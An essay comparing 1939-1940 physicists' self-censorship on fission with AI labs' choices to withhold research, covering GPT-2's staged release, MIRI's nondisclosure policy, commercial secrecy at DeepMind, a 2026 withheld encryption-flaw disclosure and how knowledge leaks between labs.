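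The best-known attempt by scientists to censor themselves began in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear weapons for years before anyone knew how to make one. In January he learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released more than one neutron, and those neutrons split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

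On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments, suggesting that they might need to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later but did not mention secrecy. The French team thought the idea had been dropped, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing the group's papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released in each split. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs. An AI lab has a similar selfish reason to withhold its methods, because it can still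 read what its rivals publish.

Szilard's friends proposed a plan that protected scientists' claims to their discoveries. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record the date, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear physicist of the time, agreed to it despite his doubts.

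Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, but he doubted that everyone would keep the agreement and feared his team would lose credit and funding if others published first. A news report had also wrongly suggested that a group in Washington had already published his team's result. The US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that one American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before the others joined the plan. In both accounts, he thought another group had already gone ahead with publishing.

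Columbia then released its papers, and the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart found that it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which then began to support research.

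Szilard had more success the next year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret.

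German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though even on his account the secrecy mattered only because the Germans made a mistake. Some historians of the German project, including Mark Walker, think the secrecy mattered less. They point out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities in 1941, and that army officials stayed with heavy water because they expected sufficiently pure graphite to be too expensive.

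In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They had not seen the connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, and without a government order, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive research on fission.

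Breit's plan worked partly because one committee made the decision instead of each author separately, a practical answer to the unilateralist's curse. He also promised to publish the papers later with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. AI labs have no comparable gatekeeper, since they can post research on their own websites. They also have no common enemy, whereas German troops were overrunning France when Breit wrote to the editors.

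### GPT-2 and MIRI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but withheld the weights of the larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages, starting with the smaller versions.

Critics called the delay futile. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that by August, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported in its own review that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

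The students' success shows that a lab gains little by withholding weights after it has explained how to produce them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have had the original insight. The case also suggests that public restraint can prompt others to publish, because the students did so partly to prove OpenAI wrong. The lack of misuse could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare.

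In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to keep very capable AI under control, announced that it would keep its new research private unless it made a specific decision to publish. Most scientists do the opposite and publish unless they have a reason not to. Two years later MIRI said that the research had made limited progress. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the secrecy had prevented any harm, or whether critics with access to the research would have found its weaknesses sooner.

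### The call to stop publishing alone

MIRI's leaders wanted the frontier labs to become more secretive too. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI set out the views of his colleague Nate Soares, who thought that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others should stop capabilities work, or "failing that, at least halt publishing". Soares believed any one of them would do some good by stopping, even if the rest carried on.

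The argument depends on Soares's belief that much alignment work has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers can't make up for lost years. If he is right, even a small delay is valuable. Bensinger acknowledges that secret capabilities work still brings dangerous AI closer, because information leaks over time, but he expects it to do so by much less than published work.

He also advises labs not to announce that they have done something while hiding how they did it. One reader of the essay replied that this can be much worse than saying nothing, because knowing that something is possible is often the first step to working out how to do it. Bensinger agreed that such an announcement can speed others up a lot.

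A lab that sells its models can hardly avoid revealing which approaches work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar abilities and described how it had trained it. DeepSeek might have developed the model anyway, but the whole field could see from o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. A lab that stopped publishing papers but kept releasing better models would therefore reveal less than before, but still a good deal.

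Individual researchers also have reasons to publish, since papers bring them status and better jobs. A proposal circulated among safety researchers in 2021 that labs should give staff the same pay and promotion for discoveries they kept secret as for ones they published. Szilard had similarly told the US government's uranium committee that young physicists who withheld papers should perhaps receive extra pay, because it was unfair to ask them for the sacrifice without compensation.

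### Safety or competition

The frontier labs have since become much more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, and cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper also reported that researchers found it harder to publish studies that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

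As the Financial Times describes it, DeepMind's policy looks mainly commercial, and the part about weaknesses is the best clue to that motive. A lab that withheld research only for safety would keep its training methods secret but disclose most flaws in its models, because rivals' models might have the same flaws, while a lab protecting its business would withhold both.

A company's motive for withholding a capability method makes little difference, because rivals can't use the method either way. But a company that withholds research for commercial reasons will publish again when it expects publicity or new recruits to be worth more than the secret. It may also suppress safety findings that other labs need.

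Secrecy may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Zeki Data, which analyses the market for technical staff, found that the lab hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks the new rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. A lab can evidently be secretive and still recruit well, since Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left in 2025, and Soares had noted in 2022 that it published less than DeepMind.

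### The encryption flaws of 2026

The labs' clearest decision to withhold a dangerous finding concerned weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

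The decision fits Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Newer encryption standards avoid the weaknesses by relying on different mathematics, but organisations need time to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. If they published the methods now, attackers could use them before most defenders were ready.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July by publishing *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Publication helped cryptographers a good deal with little benefit to attackers, because neither attack affected any system in use.

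Nobody knows how long the December secret will last. Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do so. The companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States are also doing research. They have also told attackers that the weaknesses exist, lie in the underlying mathematics, and do not affect the newer standards. This makes the weaknesses easier to find, but the companies could hardly have asked everyone to hurry without giving a reason.

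The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports continuing to look for weaknesses, since defenders need to know about them first, but it isn't an argument against withholding the methods while defenders prepare.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a lab's claims harder to check. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the July attack on HAWK was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The attack on AES was harder to check, and experts might have to confirm that even a computer-checked proof proved the right statement. The public can't run code or examine a proof for the December findings.

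Official warnings have also seemed to conflict. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be accurate, but outsiders can't judge how urgently to act without knowing what is at risk.

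Secrecy can also harm safety research. Academics who don't know how labs train their newest models may spend months on a problem the labs have already solved, or miss one that has just appeared. If labs hide safety findings as well, each has to discover the same failure for itself, perhaps through an accident. A lab can reduce this harm by publishing what went wrong and how it fixed the problem, while leaving out the training method that made the model more capable.

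Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails as "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. A government could use such knowledge for spying, and a company could use it to bargain with the government. The staff of *The Progressive* made a similar complaint about secrecy around the hydrogen bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside labs, which they need to hold the labs to account.

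Labs could partly meet these objections without publishing everything, by showing withheld research to embedded evaluators and to university safety researchers who agree to keep it confidential. That would restore much of the scrutiny, and some of the help for safety research, without giving rivals the methods. It would do less about the concentration of power, because a small group would still decide who could see the research.

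### How research gets out anyway

Companies that release their model weights limit what a lab can achieve by keeping its research secret. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and their developers often publish papers on how they trained them. Lab B in the three-lab example is such a company. Once it has made a discovery itself, the leading lab can no longer keep that discovery from anyone by staying silent. Rivals can also learn from a closed model by training their own models on its answers.

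Researchers also carry knowledge between labs when they change jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic within a day of him. According to Zeki's figures, reported by Nolan, a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

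Researchers who leave for another lab know which experiments failed and which ideas to try next, even if they take no documents with them. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists this judgment, and experience running enormous experiments, among the things that make the most coveted researchers valuable. A lab could tell each employee only what he or she needs to know, but researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues make slower progress, though that might be a benefit for a lab that wants to slow capabilities work.

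Unpublished methods leak to some developers sooner than to others. If a lab withholds a method for six months and, after two months, a rival hires someone who knows it, the rival gets the method four months early. A smaller company that can't hire such people, and wouldn't have found the method itself, still waits the full six months. The lab loses little by delaying that company, so withholding a capability method can be worthwhile even when the largest competitors will soon have it.
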